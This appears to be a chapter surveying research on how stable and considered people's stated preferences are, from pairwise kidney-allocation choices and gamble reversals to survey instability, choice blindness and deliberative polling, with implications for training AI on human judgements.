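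### Wishes that no single pair can express

Even when a question offers more options, it is still about one case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that researchers who ask about cases one at a time can miss some of what people want from a rule.

Suppose there are two food parcels, and a survey asks a woman whether the first should go to her sister or to a stranger. Above all she wants each of them to get one, but she also slightly prefers her sister. She would therefore give the first parcel to whichever of them isn't getting the second. She isn't told who that is, so her wish for fairness favours neither answer, and she chooses her sister because of her slight preference. She gives the same answer about the second parcel. A system trained on her answers will give both parcels to her sister.

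We can calculate the damage. Suppose she gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1, and each is scored from 0 to 1. Giving one parcel to each person scores 1 for fairness and 0.5 for family, for a weighted total of 0.95. Giving both to her sister scores 0 for fairness and 1 for family, for a total of 0.10.

Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this no number of A-or-B answers can reveal how much she cares about fairness, however they are analysed. The proof assumes that she gives equal weight to everything that could happen to the other parcel. If she guessed that her sister would probably get the second one, she might give the first to the stranger. In less symmetrical cases, the answers contain some trace of the wish for fairness, but analysts using standard methods can mistake it for favouritism. A preference for treating men and women equally can go undetected in the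 same way, because whether a car treats them equally depends on what it does in two matching accidents, and each question shows only one. The people in Ghent who switched victims to share the pain had a preference of this kind.

Forced choices between two options also hide how hard a decision was. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, from conflict, as when it will hit either your mother or a thousand strangers. They went back to the transcripts of the twenty kidney interviews and found that 18 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or voicing discomfort. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Adding a "tie" option would not distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference.

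### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In the experiments so far, participants chose between options. People can also show what they prefer by rating each option or putting a price on it. If they had a settled ranking, each of these methods should reveal it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later state a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is a preference reversal. An interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic published with a male student gives an example:

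| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The participant chose B every time but bid an average of 567 points for A and 400 for B. If he acted on both sets of answers, a dealer could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, buy B back for 400 and gain 150 points. When Lichtenstein asked him at the start of the interview, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

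Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the reversal is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the chance of losing. If they don't adjust enough, a bet with a big prize gets a high price. Choosing doesn't require a figure in points, so the prize has less influence and the chance of winning can count for more. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports that casino patrons in Las Vegas, like students, used different strategies for choosing and for bidding.

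As with the two prices for the coffee mug, neither answer is obviously the mistake. But the student's choices look consistent on their own. A researcher who had only asked "A or B?" would have recorded B three times out of three and had no reason to doubt it. Researchers can't detect a reversal if they collect only choices, so finding no contradictions in those choices is weak evidence that people have a settled ranking.

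### One option on the screen, or two

In the experiments with bets, people saw the bets together when they chose between them and one at a time when they set a price. Part of the reversal could therefore come from how the bets were presented rather than from the kind of answer people gave. Psychologists call these two ways of presenting options joint and separate evaluation.

Some features are easy to judge alone, and others are easy to judge only by comparison. A reader who sees only the warm reply to the woman with the bakery plan can tell at once that it is kind, but may not notice that it never mentions the rent. The omission is obvious when the blunt reply is next to it. In this case, seeing both replies brings the reader closer to the judgement they would make with more information.

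A comparison can also magnify differences that don't matter. If one reply has six tips and the other has eight, an annotator who sees both may pick the longer one for that reason, although a reader who saw either alone would not have wanted more or fewer. This is a particular problem for chatbots, because annotators usually see two replies and users usually see one. A developer who wants to know how users will react to each reply also has to show each one to some people on its own.

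## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

People can give different answers when asked the same question twice, even when the wording stays the same. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a survey in which the same American voters answered the same political questions three times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

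Opinions can change in two years, but if they changed gradually, answers from neighbouring interviews would be more alike than answers from the first and last. Converse found that answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers in the second did. Only two simple mixtures of people would produce this pattern. In one, some people deliberately switch sides at every interview. Converse dismissed this as nonsense, though some participants in the Ghent shock study did switch on purpose, to share the pain. In the other, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random.

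If 30% of people have a fixed opinion on a two-sided question and the other 70% answer at random, 65% will take the same side twice. Random answers can also look like firm opinions. If everyone is asked three times, a quarter of those answering at random will give the same answer each time, so more than a third of the people who never changed their answer would have no opinion.

Converse's model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which was whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. He estimated that fewer than a fifth of voters had a real opinion on it. The model fitted answers to the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

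### No opinion, a vague question or mixed feelings

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated that nearly all of the inconsistency came instead from vague wording and vague answer categories. Converse had already considered this objection, and had found that people who brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it. The question wasn't simply a bad one, since it worked for interested people. But they may also be better at working out what a vague question means, so Converse's finding doesn't rule out Achen's explanation.

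The political scientist Ansolabehere estimates that random error accounts for about half the variation in answers to questions on political issues, and recommends averaging the answers to several questions. If half the variation in each of five answers is independent error, error accounts for only a sixth of the variation in their average. Averaging works only if at least some people have an attitude to measure, and it doesn't show how many do.

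*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman think most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and answer by averaging whichever reasons come to mind. In an earlier report on the same survey, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), they found that about two-thirds of people gave at least one reason on each side of an issue across two interviews.

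Which explanation is right matters to anyone looking for considered views. If the teacher has no opinion, there is none to find, but if the question is vague, a clearer one might help. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the teacher has what is needed to form a view but has never weighed the schools against the size of government.

Jenke and King (2026) argue in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that neither respondents nor questions are to blame when people change their answers. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, although nothing relevant could have happened in those few minutes. Improving the wording of four standard questions made no significant difference. Pairing the repeated question with another question, asked just before it both times so that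 people would have the same thing in mind, made no significant difference either.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of choosing well, but 45% split their votes. Some may have done so to reflect the odds, rather than at random. The test of the preceding question is also a weak test of Zaller and Feldman's account, which says that chance affects which reasons come to mind. Both accounts could be right, since changes in which reasons come to mind could produce some of the randomness.

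### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

Voters can ignore most political issues, so their answers may be unusually unstable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested a choice that is harder to ignore. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

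Response stability is the share of the time that a person chooses the patient they choose more often. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sittings out of ten has a response stability of 80%. In the second study, it averaged at least 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

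Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In the second study, a window showed people which patient they had chosen after each choice and let them go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. On the divisive pairs, people also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People wavered most when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. Some may have been indifferent, in which case choosing different patients at different times isn't inconsistent.

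Keswani and colleagues then ran a larger version, with eight facts about each patient and five sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven facts favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient. One of these pairs set Patient A's nine-year wait against Patient B's four children.

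On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A person's answers in two sittings differ more often than that, because either one can be the unusual answer. Suppose each answer has a 0.2 probability of differing from the person's usual one, independently. The chance that exactly one of the two differs is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the answers match 68% of the time.

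| Chance that an answer departs from the usual one | Two sittings agree | Three sittings all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 89% | 83% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50% | 25% |

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to depart from their usual answer. If half the people never do and the other half do so 40% of the time, the average is still 20%, but answers from two sittings match 76% of the time.

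The published figures probably make people look more consistent than they are on hard pairs. Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a pair that favor the patient they chose more often, so it exceeds 50% whenever the answers don't split evenly. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score 62% to 66% on average after six to ten sittings.

The instability rises with the difficulty of the choice. Keswani and colleagues argue that this means it isn't just random noise, but random noise would produce the same pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the closer two patients' scores are, the closer the choice between them is to a coin toss.

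### Does the way people decide change too?

Answers to six pairs show little about how someone decides in general, so Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, giving each fact a weight. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices for 10,000 new pairs. Model stability measures how often the predictions agree, after allowing for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

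Two models can also disagree because 60 answers are too few to pin down the weights. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by inventing participants who always followed one rule. The rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then used dependants to break ties, and so on down a list. The figures below come from their second study:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
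| The same invented participant in different sessions | 88.6% |
| The same real participant in different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different real participants | 73.4% |

Even a perfectly consistent person would therefore show more than half of the disagreement found between a real person's sessions. The remaining nine points may not all be instability, because real people's rules may be harder to learn than the invented one. People appear to agree with themselves only six points more than with strangers. The real gap is probably wider, because Boerstler and colleagues compared strangers using models trained on all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more reliable.

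People with less stable answers are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each kind of stability, then compared the 147 people in the more stable half on both with the 153 in the less stable half on both. When each person had a separate Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap was five points with GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors for both groups.

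Some of those errors are unavoidable. If a woman departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. That error rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong about what she values.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Response stability ignores the order of a person's answers. If two people judge the same pair six times, and one answers A, A, A, B, B, B while the other answers A, B, B, A, B, A, both have a response stability of 50%. Yet the first person seems to have changed her mind, while the second seems unable to decide.

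A single switch between two sessions could be either a change of mind or noise, so researchers need at least three sessions before the order of someone's answers can help distinguish the two. Even over six sessions, someone who answered by tossing a coin would switch exactly once about 16% of the time, which could look like a change of mind. Repeating a question within each session, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps. People who contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions are probably wavering, but if their answers are consistent within each session and differ between sessions, something has changed.

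Some of the people who were unstable on both measures probably changed how they decided. In three of four tests, models trained on one session's answers made more errors for these people the further ahead they predicted. Noise makes errors common, but it doesn't make them more common as time passes.

A lasting change may still not be an improvement. Over the sessions, people with stable answers came to rely more heavily on the fact they already cared about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. An AI developer should prefer the later answers if people had worked out what mattered and the earlier ones if they had grown tired, but can't tell from the choices which happened.

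Researchers need people's reasons to tell these apart, as Keswani and colleagues conclude. They could show a participant that she used to choose A and now chooses B, and ask her why. If she says she no longer thinks a patient's convictions should count because he has already been punished, she has changed her mind. But if she says she now looks only at the number of children because it is quicker, she has mostly stopped reading the cases.

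### What people say while they decide

Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people, who explained their choices aloud on two of the pairs over which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had wavered. In one pair, Patient A had a dependant, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. Patient B had no dependants, had waited three years and would gain twenty years. Twelve of the twenty interviewees chose Patient A.

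One person found the choice really difficult and chose B based on years of life. Another thought "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose A because of the longer wait. A third chose A after imagining what ten more years with a parent would mean for a child. Each of these is a sensible way to settle a close choice, and someone who doesn't consistently put one ahead of the others could use a different one next week. Similarly, the answer given by Zaller and Feldman's teacher depended on whether schools or the size of government came to mind.

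Ten of the twenty interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise adjusted the facts before weighing them. For instance, one counted dependants only as "some" or "none" and ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small. A person who ignores small differences has to decide each time what counts as small, so her answers can change even if her principle doesn't. Missing information can have the same effect. Some interviewees cared about dependants only if they were young, but the descriptions didn't give their ages. If someone imagines a toddler the first time and a teenager the next, she may choose a different patient even though she is applying the same reason.

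### Do judgements last?

People also change their answers to trolley-like dilemmas. According to Boerstler and colleagues, a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. This is close to the range in the kidney studies, even though those ask which of two patients should get a kidney rather than whether to act or stand by.

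The kidney studies lasted two weeks at most, so they can't show whether judgements last for years. The best evidence on longer periods comes from Dickinson, who found a weak link between trolley choices made four to five years apart. This suggests that some differences between people last, but the second choice involved money instead of lives, so the finding can't show how many people would have given the same answers about lives.

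### Steady answers that people might reject

Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children will give the same answer each time they see a pair in which those numbers differ, even if they ignore the other seven facts. In Keswani and colleagues' larger study, people who used fewer facts tended to give more stable answers. Choosing participants for their consistency would therefore favour people with simple rules. The same could happen with AI annotators if a company kept only those who repeated their own ratings consistently.

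People with simple rules may not realise how simple their rules are. After the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to score how much each fact had influenced them. People with stable answers gave the scores that differed most from the weights implied by their choices, apparently because they named more facts than they used. The evidence is thin, since the difference was only just significant and didn't appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy. But suppose a woman sincerely says that the risk of rejection matters, and then learns that it never affected her choices. She may want to revise many of them, even if she gave the same answers in all five sessions.

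## What do people change when they are made to think again?

A woman might say that the risk of rejection matters in choosing between kidney patients, then learn that it never affected her choices. She can revise the choices, decide that the risk doesn't matter to her after all, or leave the conflict as it is. How people respond to such conflicts is the most direct evidence available about their considered views. Many of the most careful experiments use gambles rather than patients, because the rules of rational choice specify exactly which answers conflict.

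### Arguments for and against Savage's rule

Leonard Savage changed his mind about Allais's gambles once he noticed that most of the lottery tickets paid the same either way. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. They gave 29 people hypothetical gambles of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. The most common response was still to break Savage's rule.

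A sample of 29 can't settle much, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points to two larger recent experiments that reached the same result. In the first, 147 people chose with real money at stake. Before reading an argument, 87 of them followed Savage's rule, and afterwards 86 did. Although the total barely changed, 32 people switched from breaking the rule to following it, and 33 switched the other way.

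Of the people who read the case for the rule, 53% switched to it, and of those who read the case against it, 36% switched to the choices that Allais had defended. Some of them might have switched without reading anything, since people often change their answers when asked again. Everyone read an argument, so we can't tell how many would have done so. But if the arguments had any effect, the view people reached depended partly on which one they read.

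### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, with their own principles rather than someone else's argument. The experiment had three stages.

1. They saw 18 rules for choosing between gambles, drawn with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether it should choose for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. Six were standard rules of rational choice, six were the exact opposites of these, and six were meaningless fillers.
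2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them.
3. Whenever someone had asked for a rule and then broken it, the screen showed the rule next to the conflicting choices. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A.

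About 85% of participants asked for each standard rule, and about 10% asked for its opposite. But people who had asked for a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't asked for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The third stage produced 468 conflicts with the standard rules. In 47% of them, people changed their gambles to fit the rule. In 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict alone. These averages conceal large differences between the rules:

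| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence: ignore any part that two gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: if you prefer A to B, prefer a mix of A and C to the same mix of B and C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
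| Dominance: take the gamble with the better odds of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| The six opposite rules together | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a conflict between a person's chosen rule and their choices of gamble as a mistake if the person resolves it by changing either one. By that measure, 79% of the mistakes were in the choices of gamble and the rest were in the choice of rule. They are cautious about generalising, partly because they selected gambles on which people were likely to break the rules.

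Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90% of participants asking for it, yet people left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Many of them probably didn't see how the rule applied to the gambles in front of them, since it would be odd to choose worse odds after careful thought. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met a rule in this stage and 65% the last time. So people who leave a conflict unresolved have not necessarily decided to accept it.

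### Correcting an error or obeying the screen?

People may change their gambles because they see a mistake, or because a computer has just pointed out a contradiction. The opposite rules help to separate these explanations, since people who simply obey any rule they are shown should obey a silly one too. People changed their gambles to fit an opposite rule in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the standard rules. Among people who had asked for both a rule and its opposite, the figures were 19% for opposite rules and 40% for standard ones. Obedience may therefore explain some of the revisions, but probably not most of them.

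The evidence is much weaker for independence, though. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule again online with 500 people, participants changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Participants also took a test of reflective thinking. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If the revisions were mainly careful corrections, we would expect more reflective people to make more of them.

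One participant said that the gambles that broke the rules had been the hardest to choose between, and described "switching them all back to what the rule would pick for me". Following the rule is a sensible way to settle a close choice, but this person may have had no firm preference for it to correct.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data one rule at a time, weighting people more equally regardless of how many conflicts they had. For the first two rules in the table, people were significantly more likely to revise their gambles than they were for the opposite rule. The differences for the other four were not significant, and are less informative than they look. For example, people resolved 79% of their conflicts with the consistency rule by changing their gambles, but they had only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison.

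The team then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using only the rule about A, B and C. On average, people who had broken the rule changed their gambles to fit it in 21% of conflicts, compared with 7% for its opposite. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than in the original data, where the same calculation gives 71% and 17%. Participants also seem to have been confused about the rules, and an experiment can't show which rules people endorse if many of them don't understand them. While 78% asked for the rule, 51% asked for its opposite, so at least 29% asked for both, although the two always pick different gambles.

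Bayle and colleagues suggest that the results for independence may be weak because people reject the rule, or because it is too complicated for them to notice when they have broken it. Choices that break the rule reflect a considered view only if people understand the rule and reject it.

### Counting the people who never wanted the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look too attractive. Nielsen and Rehbeck had shown the rules alongside silly opposites, which would make almost any rule seem wise. Their screens also listed each gamble's prizes separately, which hid some of the reasons people might have for breaking a rule.

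One such reason is regret. In one of Herweg and colleagues' pairs, both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying something and the second only 58%. Dominance therefore favours the first. But a single random number determines what both gambles would pay, and for one number in five the first pays nothing while the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out like that might choose the second gamble and stand by it.

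Herweg and colleagues ran their version in Bonn with 237 people. They showed what both gambles would pay for each number, left out the silly rules, and called the others "choice assistants". Everyone looked again at all their decisions, including those that did not conflict. With these changes, an average of 61% of people asked for each of the four rules, from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. In about a quarter of all cases, someone broke a rule and ended up in a position the researchers could clearly interpret. They class 70% of these violations as intentional and 30% as mistakes.

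Much of the contrast with the earlier result comes from whom each study counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had asked for the rule at the start. Herweg and colleagues include everyone. They call a violation intentional if the person broke the rule at first and, after the chance to revise, still breaks it and doesn't ask for it. When they left out the people who hadn't asked for the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Mistakes then clearly outnumbered intentional violations of dominance, but neither was significantly more common for the other three rules.

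Both ways of counting can mislead. Nielsen and Rehbeck's count leaves out the people most likely to reject a rule. Herweg and colleagues count someone as breaking a rule on purpose if she prefers to choose for herself, breaks the rule and then changes nothing. But she may agree with the rule and still want to choose for herself, and she can leave her answer unchanged without reflecting on it, like the employees who stayed in whatever pension plan they were given.

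### Do revised answers last?

If people revise their choices towards something they really prefer, they should arrive at similar answers on different days. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the exercise.

The students saw each choice in several forms. For example, one form showed an investment as two stages of chance, and another showed the same investment with the final odds worked out. Among students who attended both sessions, 26% of answers initially differed between these two forms. The researchers then put each pair of conflicting answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students could change either answer, or both.

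By the end of the second session, the 26% had fallen to 9%. Across six comparisons of this kind, the rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. In about 14% of cases, both at the start and at the end, students took a different risk at age 50 if the question included an earlier decision to turn down a safe investment. They may have been comparing what they could win with what they had given up, a reason some people would defend. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, which predicts that people take more risks after turning down the safe option. But in the revised answers, about as many choices became more cautious as became bolder.

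To check whether students changed their answers just because they were invited to, the researchers also showed them pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the conflicting pairs. This rules out aimless switching but not pressure to be consistent, because a student who only wanted to look consistent would also leave a matching pair alone. Only about 1% admitted that they revised an inconsistent pair to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and 3% that they left one unchanged for that reason.

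When asked why they had revised their answers, students chose "I made a mistake when I first chose" 46% of the time, and 38% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rules. But the second seems to describe a preference that the student constructed during the experiment, rather than one that an error had been hiding.

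Comparing the two sessions is the best test of whether the revisions brought people closer to a settled view. The share of a student's choices that matched between sessions was 68.1% before any revision and 72.2% after. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which could justify a different choice, but even among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. If each of their answers had the same chance of departing from a fixed preference, that chance would have fallen from about 16% to 13%. The students became much more consistent within each session, but only slightly more likely to give the same answers in both.

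In the statistical model that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, the students' revisions also had no systematic effect on their average willingness to take risks, but the variance of the random error fell by about 70%. Students did pick the riskier option slightly more often as they revised. In the model, this shift comes from the reduction in error, because random answers bring any uneven split between two options closer to 50–50. If the model is right, most students preferred the riskier options all along, and random error produced many of their cautious first answers. Averaging those first answers would therefore make the group look more cautious than it was.

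### Thinking harder about moral cases

Most people accept transitivity when someone explains it, but people don't agree on a rule for sacrificing one person to save five. Psychologists who study moral reflection therefore can't simply point out an error, so they encourage people to think more, or differently, and see whether their answers change.

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had some people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging sacrificial dilemmas. These people were more willing than the others to harm one person to save several. In a second experiment, people read a strong or a weak argument defending sex between consenting adult siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive only when people had extra time to think. These results seemed to show that reflection makes people respond to the quality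 of reasons. But the effects of reflection did not replicate well when another team repeated both experiments in preregistered studies published in 2022, so the original results now provide little support for that conclusion.

Philosophers should be a favourable case for reflection, since they have often spent years thinking about these dilemmas. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which philosophers and other academics saw versions of the trolley problem. They also asked them to choose between two responses to a deadly disease, describing the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. The order and the wording affected philosophers' answers at least as much as those of other academics.

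Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order and wording on their answers. Philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment were no more resistant. A week of thought might do more than a short delay, but many of these people had already thought about the issue.

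In an earlier study by the same pair, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), philosophers judged a series of cases and then said whether they endorsed the general principles behind them. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that someone intends as worse than harm they merely foresee. The order of the cases substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. This finding is more troubling for reflective equilibrium, because the philosophers may well have made their principles fit their judgements, as the method recommends, when those judgements already depended on the order of the cases. A person can therefore reach a coherent position because of which case they happened to see first.

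Other experiments give people a particular way to think. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman used a version of the veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), they report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want. Afterwards, 38% of them approved of pushing the man in the ordinary dilemma, compared with 24% of those who hadn't done the exercise.

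The exercise also made people more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities and to favour self-driving cars that save as many lives as possible. People who only imagined others' perspectives did not shift in the same way, so the effect seems to come from impartial thinking in particular.

But this exercise favors one answer. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people survives five times in six if the man is pushed, and one time in six if he isn't, so a selfish person behind the veil will choose to push. Rawls's own version of the veil withholds the odds, partly to prevent this kind of calculation from deciding the matter. A participant could also accept the arithmetic and still think it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley. The exercise is a good way to test whether people's answers depend on whose position they imagine, but it doesn't show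 that they would keep their later answers after hearing objections to the exercise.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested the assumption that someone who explains a choice clearly and without hesitation endorses it. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. A hidden patch on the form then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so a person who had agreed that something was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable.

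When the researchers asked people to read out and discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two that had been switched. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Hall and Johansson call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness, but that would hardly explain why they defended the new position so well.

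Giving reasons can also change what people think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for those answers.

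This creates a problem for any study that asks people to justify their choices and treats the justification as evidence of endorsement. The woman with the kidney form might argue well for Patient B because B was ticked on her form, even if she had meant to tick A, and making that argument could make her more likely to choose B next time. Researchers could reduce this risk by having people choose again before they explain their choice. They could also ask for the best case against the choice, and test whether people notice when someone misreports their answer. Someone who defends either answer with equal conviction probably doesn't have a considered view, but noticing the misreport doesn't prove that a person has one, since people can remember a careless tick.

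### What discussion changes

In the experiments so far, people reflected mostly alone. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, adds information and group discussion. Researchers recruit a sample that resembles the public, ask for its opinions, and send balanced briefing papers. They then bring the participants together to talk in small groups with moderators and to put questions to experts. Afterward, they ask for the participants' opinions again.

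In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports large changes in opinion, mostly towards agreement between the parties. Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees, for instance, fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. Democrats' support for some of their own side's expensive proposals also fell. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending, and its views changed much less.

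Those shifts are much larger than the ones Benjamin and colleagues found in attitudes to risk, and they went in particular directions. Averaging the voters' initial answers would not have revealed those directions, however many people were surveyed. But several things could have influenced people at once, including facts, arguments, courteous company and the knowledge that they were taking part in something important. We can't tell from the results how much each contributed, or whether different briefing papers would have led to different conclusions.

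How people's views change when they discuss an issue depends a good deal on whom they discuss it with. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in Colorado in which small groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from liberal Boulder talked with one another, as did people from conservative Colorado Springs. Opinions within most groups became more alike, but the two towns moved further apart because the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative.

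Less is known about how long opinions from a deliberative poll last. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed their participants again about a year after the Texas weekend and found that they differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. The researchers attribute this mainly to greater interest in politics. Deliberation therefore had a lasting effect, but people can stay interested in politics without keeping the views they held at the end of the weekend on issues such as refugees.

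### When reflection leads to a stable answer

Reflection works best as a check when people agree on a simple rule and can see that a quick answer breaks it. Someone who picks A from A, B and C, but picks B when C is removed, will often correct herself without needing to be persuaded that the rule is good. The Moral Machine users who moved the status slider to "equal" may have been in a similar position, if they already believed that a homeless person's life counts as much as a doctor's. Researchers have good reason to treat such corrections as closer to a considered view, especially if people make them again weeks later.

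But consistency alone can't settle questions that set one good reason against another. In the kidney survey, a nine-year wait and four dependent children both matter, and people can make their answers consistent by giving more weight to either one. The results from philosophers suggest that something as arbitrary as the order of the cases can determine which one they favor. On such questions, a group may never agree on one patient, however long its members think.

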